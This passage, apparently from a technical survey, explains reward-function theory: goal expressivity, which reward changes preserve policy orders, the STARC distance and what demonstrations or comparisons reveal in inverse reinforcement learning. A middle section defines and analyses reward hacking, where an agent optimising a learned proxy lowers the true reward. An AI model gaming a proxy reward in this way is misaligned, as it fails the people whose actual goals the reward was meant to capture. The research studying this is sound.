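Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and worked out, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy orders that the other can. One of the 17, linear temporal logic, builds statements about a whole history from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each statement is true or false of a history, and a policy ranks higher the more likely it is to make the statement true.

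This language can express "press button A only finitely often", meaning that the agent eventually stops pressing A for good, but a reward function cannot. If an agent presses A at each step with probability ε above zero, it will almost certainly keep pressing A forever, however small ε is. All such agents therefore fail equally, and only the agent with ε = 0 succeeds. But a small change in a policy changes its expected discounted return only slightly, so the return cannot be the same for every positive ε and then jump at zero.

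A reward function can easily express "pressing A is better than pressing B, and pressing B is better than pressing C" by assigning rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If each choice leads with certainty to a single history, temporal logic can only sort the three histories into true and false, so at least two of them must tie. This second gap seems more serious in practice, because nearly every real decision involves more than two grades of outcome, while any machine that eventually stops running will have pressed its buttons only finitely many times.

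Multi-objective rewards can express both instructions if the designer may use any rule to combine the separate expected returns. They can also handle the varied menu, with one reward for fish, another for meat and a minimum for each. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it. But to reach the full expressive power that Subramani and colleagues describe, a designer may need one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, or ten million for an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. They also suspect that no general method can optimise goals in the most expressive languages efficiently.

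*Reward machines* are a compromise that adds a small memory to a reward function. They can record what was for lunch, but they still cannot express the instruction about pressing A finitely often. Researchers have made early attempts to learn reward machines and temporal-logic formulas from data.

### Whether an approximation is enough

A scalar reward that cannot match a goal exactly might still come close. Skalse and Abate ask whether the worst-case regret from replacing a multi-objective goal with a scalar reward can be bounded, but leave the question open. No useful bound covers every case. In the example of the two residents, under any scalar reward, either it is optimal to always help the same resident or all policies are equally good. Either way, some optimal policy leaves one resident with nothing, although both could have expected 5.

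Yet a little memory nearly solves that problem. If the state records whom the robot helped last, a scalar reward function can reward it for taking turns. The resident who goes first then gets about 5.26 and the other about 4.74, only 0.26 less than with the coin toss. It is still unknown which goals and environments allow such a small loss, and how much memory it takes.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that people's values may not form a preference ranking at all. Completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, is the most exposed to this objection. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that are hard to compare, such as justice and mercy. Someone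 who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds £10 to the salary, whereas someone torn between medicine and music will still be torn after the same offer. A reward function has to give the two careers equal or unequal numbers, and neither describes that person. A ranking also omits the reasons behind it, which people rely on in situations they have never ranked.

A related worry is that human choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply by separating the statement of a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This deals with people who make mistakes, but not with incomparable values, because the theorem assumes completeness.

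The more promising reply is that an approximation may be enough. An AI system has to do something even when the options are incomparable, and Abel and colleagues allow a task to be a *partial* ordering of policies. A reward function then succeeds if it gets every comparison the person makes right, however it orders the rest. For example, if a person finds medicine and music incomparable, a reward function that ranks medicine slightly higher doesn't contradict anything the person believes.

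A system that optimises hard could act on these arbitrary differences and give up all mercy for a little more justice. If the person would reject that extreme, their rejection is another comparison the reward function should match, and the example of the two residents shows that a scalar function may be unable to. Regret also needs a new definition, because someone with gaps in their ranking has no single true reward function to measure it against. One option is to guarantee that the loss is small under every reward function that agrees with the person's firm comparisons. The more the person leaves undecided, or changes their mind about over time, the more functions the guarantee would have to cover.

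## When two reward functions amount to the same goal

Two reward functions can assign different rewards to almost every step and still describe the same goal. A learner that recovers either one has then succeeded, so a theory of reward learning needs a standard for which differences matter. The weaker of two natural standards requires only that the reward functions have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires that they have the same policy order.

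The kitchen robot shows the difference between the two. Under its original reward function, constant scrubbing was slightly worse than always resting. If we halve the penalty for scrubbing a clean kitchen, from 1 to 0.5, the best policy is still to scrub when the kitchen is dirty and rest when it is clean, because scrubbing a clean kitchen is still penalized. But constant scrubbing is now worth about 4.15, much more than always resting. An agent that finds the best policy will behave identically under either function, but one whose training stops short of it may behave differently.

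Skalse and Abate, in their paper on inverse reinforcement learning, prove that such pairs exist in every environment larger than one state with two actions. They also show that two functions have the same optimal policies exactly when each state s can be given a number ψ(s), its value under the second function, that meets two conditions. For every action that is optimal under the first function, the second function's expected reward plus the discounted ψ of the next state must equal ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be less than ψ(s). The shortfall can be any size, so two functions that meet this weaker standard can still rank the remaining policies very differently.

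### Three changes that preserve the policy order

The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the kitchen, where γ is 0.9, let the dirty state have potential 0 and the clean state −10. This subtracts 9 from the reward for the step from dirty to clean and adds 1 to the reward for every step that begins and ends with a clean kitchen. The original function gave the robot 10 for making the kitchen clean, while the new one gives it 1 for every step that ends with the kitchen clean. Both subtract 1 for each scrub. Rewarding the robot for making the kitchen clean and rewarding it for keeping the kitchen clean are the same goal here, because the discounted total of 1 per step forever is 10.

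Shaping is harmless because the additions cancel over the course of a history. Each state's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out again, with the same weight, when the agent takes its next step. Only the first state's potential has nothing to cancel it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The return of every history from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, whatever the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where all states have the same potential.

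The leftover term does matter when comparing different starting points. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that when two collections of histories start from different mixtures of states, some potential reverses the comparison between them. In the kitchen, a dirty start is worth 8.54 under both functions, but a clean start is worth 0 under the original and 10 under the shaped version. The robot can't choose where it starts, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. But an owner who used these values to decide whether to give it a dirty kitchen or a clean one would get opposite answers from the two functions.

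There is a similar freedom in choosing a reward function for a language model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents a proof that if any amount that depends only on the prompt is added to the reward for every response, the predicted human comparisons stay the same, and so does the optimal policy when training includes an entropy bonus. The prompt corresponds to the starting state.

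The second harmless change is *successor redistribution*, which moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. A scrub in the dirty kitchen earns 9 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, or 7 on average. Those rewards can be replaced by any pair with the same average, such as −1 for success and 39 for failure. The new function rewards failure instead of success, yet in this kitchen it gives every policy the same expected return as before. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that never happens, such as a clean kitchen turning dirty.

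The third change, *positive scaling*, multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 26 that two reward functions have the same policy order in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

The reason is again the linearity of returns. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that, for single-step decisions, if two reward functions rank all policies alike, then returns under one can be converted into returns under the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between policies A and B has an expected return halfway between theirs under both functions, and a biased coin moves it proportionally closer to one of them. The conversion must preserve these proportions, so it can only take this form. The multiplication is positive scaling,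 and in longer problems, shaping and redistribution account for all the changes that add the same constant to every policy's return.

A reward function for the kitchen has eight entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Shaping and redistribution span six of the eight dimensions. The remaining two describe, in effect, how scrubbing compares with resting in each state, and scaling makes their overall size irrelevant. In general, an environment with |S| states and |A| actions leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions that can affect the policy order.

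### Proxies that can never be hacked

A learned reward function will rarely match the true one this exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for a more forgiving condition that would still make optimisation safe. They use the word *proxy* for the function a system maximises in place of the true reward, and *reward hacking* for poor true performance that results from optimising an imperfect proxy. Two reward functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

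$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The definition allows ties, so a proxy might be unhackable even though it ignores some distinctions that people care about.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning more of those two rooms gains at least 1 and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on their size. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that treats them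 as equal is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe cases fail once the robot may act at random. For example, under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0, but its true reward is 1. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

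Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens over the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they have the same policy order or at least one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. The proof again relies on linearity. Unless the two functions increase in the same direction, some small change to the agent's behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

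The same result holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because either restriction still allows a policy's action probabilities to vary slightly in every direction.

If the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that orders the policies differently and is still unhackable. Gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to switch order produces such a proxy, because the two policies then tie, and a tie is not a reversal. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in a finite environment, but it may allow few such proxies. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Reward functions can produce only 12 of those orders, and in each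 of them only two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making all four policies tie. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison to two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the learned reward, and obtains an unhackable pair of reward functions. That guarantee does not cover what the agent does while moving from one policy to the other.

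Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised, but they also call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy and a true reward as a hackable pair if some policy scores badly by the proxy and very well by the true reward, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

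The second half of their conclusion does not follow from the theorem. A single reversed comparison does not show how much true reward could be lost, or whether training will reach the reversal, which depends on how far the agent optimises. The theorem does show that a proxy that omits details cannot be perfectly safe for an agent free to adjust its probabilities. Any useful guarantee therefore has to tolerate some loss, which requires a measure of how far apart two goals are.

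### The STARC distance, step by step

Comparing the two functions' numbers directly does not work, as the earlier example of the kitchen rewards and their tiny negatives showed, and two practical alternatives also have problems. A developer can check the learned function on held-out examples, but an agent that optimises it will move into situations unlike those examples. The developer can instead train an agent on the learned function and score its behaviour by the true reward, but this takes a lot of computation, and a bad score might result from the training rather than the learned function.

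Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead remove the differences that don't matter before measuring anything. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and successor redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its length, so that scaling no longer matters. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
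3. *Measure.* Take the ordinary distance between the two results and halve it, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

Writing c(R) for the canonical version of R, and two vertical bars on each side for length (the square root of the sum of squares), the distance between two non-trivial reward functions is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

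STARC distances differ in how the representative is chosen and how length is measured. This one, which Skalse and Abate use as their standard, has as its representative the shortest function that potential shaping and redistribution can produce. With one state and three actions, a reward function is a list of three numbers. Potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three, and redistribution has no second state to move reward to, so subtracting the mean gives the shortest representative.

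| Reward function | Mean subtracted | Divided by length | Distance from (3, 0, 0) | Worst loss under (3, 0, 0), as a share of its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0 | none |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.26 | half |
| (0, 3, 0) | (−1, 2, −1) | (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) | 0.87 | all |
| (−3, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 1) | (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41) | 1 | all |

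The distance between two reward functions is the sine of half the angle between their canonical versions. The last three functions in the table are at angles of 30, 120 and 180 degrees from the first.

When there are several states, *STARC* offers an easier representative. Choose any fixed policy π, write V(s) for its expected return from state s, and set

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

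where S′ is the random next state. For the kitchen, let π be "always rest". Under the original function V is 0 in both states, so the canonical rewards are simply averages: 7 for scrubbing a dirty kitchen, −1 for scrubbing a clean one and 0 for resting. Under the function that gives 1 for every step ending in a clean kitchen, V is 0 when the kitchen is dirty and 10 when it is clean. Scrubbing a dirty kitchen now earns −0.2 on average, and the term for the next state adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, which makes 7 again. The other entries match too, as do all those of the strange function that pays for failed scrubs. The three functions are therefore at distance zero from one another.

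### What a small distance guarantees

A distance is *sound* if it puts an upper limit on regret. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

Suppose an agent changes from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. The left side is how much worse π₂ does than π₁ under R₁, and the bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. If the distance is small, any such change worsens performance under R₁ by at most a small fraction of that gap.

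A distance is *complete* if it also puts a lower limit on the worst case. For some constant L above zero, some change of this kind must always cause a loss of at least L times the same gap times the distance. Two trivial functions must also be at distance zero. Without completeness, two functions could be far apart even if confusing them did almost no harm. Theorems 36 and 37 in Skalse and Abate establish that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

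The row for (2, 1, 0) in the table shows where the worst loss comes from. An agent that takes the first and third actions equally often gets 1.5 per step under (3, 0, 0) and 1 under (2, 1, 0). An agent that always takes the second action gets 0 under (3, 0, 0) and 1 under (2, 1, 0). Because the two policies score equally under (2, 1, 0), that function permits a switch from the first policy to the second. The switch loses 1.5 out of a possible 3 under (3, 0, 0), which is the most any permitted switch can lose.

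In the last two rows the worst loss is the entire range, although the distances are 0.87 and 1, so the distance tracks the worst loss only up to constant factors. By Proposition 31, sound and complete distances also match one another only up to such factors. If a sequence of learned functions converges to the true one under one of these distances, it converges under all of them, but different distances may rank two mediocre candidates differently. The theorems also show only that U exists for a given environment. If U is large, the guarantee is useful only when the distance is very small.

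One of two earlier distances is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2020. It removes potential shaping from both reward functions and then measures how strongly the results correlate over a chosen distribution of states and actions, so it does not require knowing the transition function. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on regret for optimal policies, but Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC is not sound. The bound grows with the size of the rewards, not with the range of returns that policies can obtain.

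In the kitchen example, suppose we add a million to both the original reward function and its negative whenever a clean kitchen turns dirty while the robot rests. This never happens, so the two functions still rank all policies in opposite orders. But EPIC's calculation includes the impossible step, which makes the functions almost perfectly correlated and the EPIC distance between them almost zero.

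DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Blake Wulfe and colleagues published in 2022, does use the transition function. It still removes only potential shaping, not redistribution, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any bound on regret.

Skalse and colleagues tested whether the theory made a practical difference by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, DARD 0.782, and a STARC distance that measured length in the same way 0.856. The choice of how to measure length could matter even more. With a different choice, the correlation for EPIC's method of canonicalising fell to 0.052. The STARC distance was designed for every pair of policies, yet it predicted regret well in an experiment that counted regret only between optimal policies, which is encouraging. But the reward functions were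 random, and learned ones usually go wrong in more systematic ways.

A second test, on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, is less reassuring. The researchers estimated the distances by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates correctly placed the reward with an added second target closer to the true reward than a random function, and the negative of the true reward furthest away. However, a version of the true reward that differed only by potential shaping came out at about 0.90, although its real distance is 0. Estimates like these can rank candidates, but they can't show that any candidate is close enough for the regret guarantee to apply.

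### A strict standard in one environment

The policy order is a strict standard because it requires two reward functions to rank every pair of policies the same way. The functions (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) both make the first action best, so an agent that fully optimises either one loses nothing if it was the wrong one. The loss of half the range occurs only when an agent moves between two suboptimal policies. This may never happen in training, which is an argument for a more lenient measure. But a distance based only on optimal policies would not capture what happens when training stops early. Which measure is better depends on how reliably a particular system reaches the optimum.

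The standard also applies to only one transition function and one discount factor. If the robot gets a better sponge, so that scrubbing always works, the original function still favours scrubbing a dirty kitchen, but the function that rewards failed scrubs now gives −1 for scrubbing and 0 for resting. If the robot keeps the old sponge but the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.1, scrubbing when dirty and resting when clean is still worth about 7.14 under the original function. Under the function that gives 1 for each step ending in a clean kitchen, it is worth about −0.11, and the robot does better to leave the kitchen dirty.

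Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on the transition function a meaningful limitation, because an evaluator can use the transition function of the place where the system will operate, or sample from it. This answer is reasonable for a robot that will work in a known kitchen, but it is less helpful to a developer who sells robots to thousands of households.

One remedy is to keep the discount factor fixed and require both reward functions to rank policies the same way under every transition function. Potential shaping and positive scaling meet this requirement, since neither involves the transition probabilities. Redistribution generally doesn't, as the example of the better sponge shows. This suggests, but does not prove, that two reward functions agree in every environment exactly when they differ only by shaping and scaling.

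Skalse and Abate give a counterexample in which a lever releases either a red ball or a blue one. The first reward function gives 1 for red and 0.5 for blue, the second gives 0.5 for red and 1 for blue, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the odds, each pull has a fixed average reward under each function, and the two averages are either both positive or both zero. Under both functions, a policy is better the more often and the sooner it pulls the lever. The functions therefore order policies the same way in every environment, yet no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other.

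The two reward functions would disagree if the agent could choose between a guaranteed red ball and a guaranteed blue one, but no single environment offers that choice, because the lever has the same odds for every policy. Two functions can differ only by shaping and scaling if they must rank all probability distributions over histories from the same starting state alike, including those that no policy could produce. Requiring agreement in every environment is slightly weaker, and Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which pairs of functions satisfy it. They see little immediate use for a stricter standard, since the learning methods they study could not guarantee that a learned function meets it.

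*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) solves a related problem by showing when two transition functions lead to the same optimal actions under every reward function that depends on the state and action. This happens when the same matrix converts the values of states under one transition function into their values under the other for every deterministic policy. Nobody has yet given a comparable condition for two reward functions when the environment varies, and a distance that is zero exactly when two goals agree everywhere would need one.

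## What data can reveal about a reward function, and what it cannot

A learner never sees a person's reward function, only data that depends on it. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, a limitation called partial identifiability. Theorists usually study it by assuming that the behavioural model is correct and the data unlimited, which gives an upper limit on what any learner could learn from that kind of data.

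### Reward functions that share the same data

The standard definitions come from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The paper models a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function R to the data f(R) that a person with that reward function would produce. The data might be a policy, a ranking of clips or a set of probabilities. The function f partitions all reward functions into cells, where two reward functions share a cell if f gives the same result for both. A sensible learner ends up in the cell that contains the true reward function, but the data cannot distinguish the true one from the others in that cell. The reward function is fully identifiable if every cell contains just one function. Otherwise it is identifiable *up to* the changes that turn one member of a cell into another.

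Ambiguity may do no harm. Let g stand for whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward function, such as the best policy in a given environment. This use *tolerates the ambiguity* of the data if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. It then makes no difference which member of the cell the learner picks. If the data cannot show whether the kitchen robot's owner cares about making the kitchen clean or keeping it clean, the robot can still do the right thing in that kitchen, because both reward functions rank its policies the same way. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes the same approach to situations with several agents. Instead of the exact reward, it looks for one that leads to approximately the same best responses.

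No algorithm can reduce the ambiguity by processing the data, because two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result of any calculation on it. Even someone who knew the exact value of every action, Q\*, could not detect successor redistribution, since moving reward between possible next states leaves those values unchanged. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour cannot reveal it either, because they depend on the reward function only through Q\*.

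Skalse and Abate measure the size of a cell by its *diameter*, the largest STARC distance between any two of its members. A diameter of 0 means all members rank policies the same way, and 1 is the maximum.

### What demonstrations reveal in one environment

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner does the cleaning and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. They scrub about 70 percent of the time when the kitchen is dirty and 27 percent of the time when it is clean, and otherwise rest. The logarithm of the odds gives the difference in value between the two actions. Scrubbing is better than resting by 0.85 in the dirty kitchen and worse by 1 in the clean one. A learner can turn these two numbers directly into a reward function that gives −0.85 for resting in a dirty kitchen, −1 for scrubbing a clean one and 0 for everything else.

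This looks nothing like the original, which gives 10 for making the kitchen clean. Yet it lowers the expected return of every policy by the same 8.54. Always resting falls from 0 to −8.54 and constant scrubbing from −0.24 to −8.78, so resting is still slightly better. The method works in general because of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^*(S') - V^*(s)\big] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

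where V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s onwards. The right side is how far an action falls short of the best one, which the action frequencies reveal. The left side is the true reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, and averaging over next states. The learner has therefore found the true reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour (Theorem 45) and maximum causal entropy behaviour (Theorem 46) leave exactly this much ambiguity. Neither change affects the policy order, so every cell has diameter 0 (Corollary 48), and the learner recovers the policy order in the environment where it observed the person.

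*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. When the starting distribution and transition probabilities are fixed, behaviour under an entropy bonus identifies the reward up to potential shaping and changes to steps that have probability zero. Economists studying sequential choices had already encountered the same ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and stresses that the ambiguity lies in the model, not in any particular estimation method.

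Optimal behaviour reveals much less. If the owner always scrubs when the kitchen is dirty and rests when it is clean, an observer learns which action is better in each state but not by how much. By Theorem 47, an observer who knows every optimal action in every state can determine the reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. That is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment but, by Proposition 49, not generally enough to determine the policy order.

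Even the guarantee about optimal policies fails if the person breaks ties. Someone who likes two brands of soap equally may always buy the one on the left. An observer cannot tell this habit from a preference, and a learner that wrongly assumes the person is indifferent may buy a soap the person dislikes.

So an imperfect demonstrator can reveal more than a perfect one, if the model of their mistakes is right.

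In practice, a learner sees what people do, not their whole policy, so it gets no direct evidence about situations that never come up. Skalse and colleagues show that this adds little ambiguity for Boltzmann-rational people, because they try every action and eventually reach every state they can. But an optimal person may avoid many states. For example, a learner watching a flawless driver can infer that driving into the ditch beside the road is not worth it, but almost nothing else about the ditch.

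### What comparisons reveal

Noisy comparisons can identify the reward function almost completely, even though a comparison seems to carry less information than a demonstration. If a judge prefers one clip to another 73 percent of the time, a learner can use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer that the preferred clip's total reward is 1 higher. If the judge also compares a single step with an empty clip, whose total is 0, the learner can calculate that step's reward directly from the frequency. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible clips, including single-step and empty ones, leave only the rewards for impossible steps unknown.

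If the judge never makes mistakes, each comparison shows only which clip is better. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, the rewards could be 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 0. An agent choosing between B and an even chance of A or C should take the gamble in the first case, because its expected reward of 1.5 is more than 1, and B in the second, because 2 is more than 1.5. Comparisons of longer clips can sometimes distinguish these cases, for example by setting two Bs in a row against one A. In some environments, such comparisons leave only the overall scale of the rewards unknown, while in others, almost any change to the rewards that keeps the steps in the same order has no effect on the comparisons.

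One remedy is to ask people to choose between gambles, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. With unlimited data and a correct model, the sources compare as follows:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Does it give the policy order in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions | any that keep the same actions optimal | no, only the optimal policies |
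| Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy policy | potential shaping, successor redistribution | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible clips | changes to impossible steps | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, changes to unreachable steps | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible clips | at least positive scaling and changes to impossible steps | not always |
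| Choices between gambles over complete histories | as for noisy comparisons of complete histories, plus positive scaling | yes |

The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If judges make mistakes because they are distracted, and not because the clips are nearly equal, the frequency of their choices doesn't measure how strong their preferences are. Assuming unlimited data is also optimistic. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge chooses the worse of two clips that differ in reward by 10 about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the worse of two that differ by 20 about once in 485 million. No real set of comparisons could separate the two cases, though the difference might matter a great deal to an agent weighing risks.

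*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, notes that comparisons of a language model's answers determine only the differences in reward between them. These differences are enough to pick the best of several answers, but they cannot show whether the best answer is any good, so they are not enough for a system that must decide whether to answer at all.

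*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies a further ambiguity in models that give each answer a spread as well as an average reward, to allow for disagreement between people. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The paper proposes adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds. For example, if an answer's reward is normally distributed, with an 84 percent chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50 percent chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. Two thresholds are enough to identify both quantities for every answer, and a simulation in the paper recovered them. But the thresholds have to mean the same thing to all raters, and comparison data cannot confirm that they do.

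### Why a learned reward may fail in a new environment

These guarantees mostly concern the environment in which the learner collected its data. A small change can undo them, as a medical example shows.

Suppose an operation cures half of the patients who have it and kills the other half, and declining it is worth 0. Under one reward function, a cure and death are each worth 1. Under another, a cure is worth 101 and death −99. The operation is worth 1 on average under both, so a Boltzmann-rational patient accepts it equally often with either function. The two functions differ by successor redistribution, and no number of observed choices can distinguish them.

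Now suppose the patient goes to another hospital, where the chance of a cure is 0.49. Under the first function, the operation is still worth 1. Under the second, it is worth

$$0.49 \times 101 + 0.51 \times (-99) = -1$$

so the patient should decline. An assistant that learned the wrong function at the first hospital would give the wrong advice at the second, although the odds have changed by only one percentage point.

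With larger stakes, an even smaller change would matter. If a cure is worth 1 + k and death 1 − k, the average at the first hospital is always 1, but at the second it is 1 − 0.02k, which can be any number depending on k. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can have any average reward in the new environment.

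Skalse and Abate turn this into a statement about optimal policies. If successor redistribution does not change the data a behavioural model produces, those data cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under any other transition function (Theorem 52). Every cell then has diameter 1 in the new environment (Theorem 53), so whatever the true reward is, the learner's data also fit a reward function that gives very different results after the change. Both theorems apply to all three standard models.

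The hidden rewards need not be large if the environments differ more. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid that tries to go right but moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If leftward moves have the opposite rewards, the two functions are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a grid where the robot never slips, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A developer who learned a reward function in a simulation more slippery than the real world could get a robot that heads the wrong way.

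A change of discount factor causes similar trouble through potential shaping. Suppose a traveller can go straight home for a reward of 1, or stop at a shop on the way for no reward. Now add 180 for arriving at the shop and subtract 200 for the step from the shop to home. If the traveller's discount factor is 0.9, these changes cancel, because 0.9 × 200 = 180, and the traveller's behaviour stays the same. But if an AI system uses the altered reward function with a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, which is more than the reward for going straight home.

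The general result, given in Theorems 54 and 55, is that a model that cannot detect potential shaping cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under a different discount factor, and every cell again has diameter 1. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect which state comes next. This matters for outer alignment because people may want an AI system to be more patient than the people it learned from.

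### Several environments, several experts and direct questions

If behaviour in one environment leaves too many reward functions possible, observing the same person in another may help. Suppose a third hospital cures 60 percent of patients. The operation is worth 1 there if both outcomes are worth 1, but 21 if a cure is worth 101 and death −99. The patient's choices at two hospitals with different cure rates then give two equations for the two unknown rewards, which is enough to find both. An operation with more possible outcomes requires observations from more hospitals.

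Researchers have worked on this remedy since at least *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work aimed to copy behaviour in the environments where it was observed. It instead uses several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones.

Observing people who share a reward function but discount the future differently can provide the same kind of information as observing one person in different environments. In the example of the shop, a traveller with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the altered detour at 180 − 160 = 20, so their behaviour would reveal the alteration. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that one agent's behaviour determines the reward function only up to an arbitrary value for each state, and that observing two agents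 with different discount rates can be enough to remove this ambiguity in a standard class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

The general condition comes from counting equations. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and action, and expert i maximises causal entropy with weight α on the entropy bonus. Then the reward satisfies

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_i}\big[V_i(S')\big]$$

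where the observer knows the policy π, the discount factor γ and the transition function τ of each expert, but not the values V. With one expert, any choice of V gives a reward function that fits. With two, the right sides must agree for every state and action, which gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown values. Adding a constant to all rewards never changes either expert's behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The two experts identify the reward up to that constant exactly when the equations leave nothing else free. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a rank condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient, and that it is easy to check. The paper also covers rewards built from given features and transition probabilities that are known only approximately.

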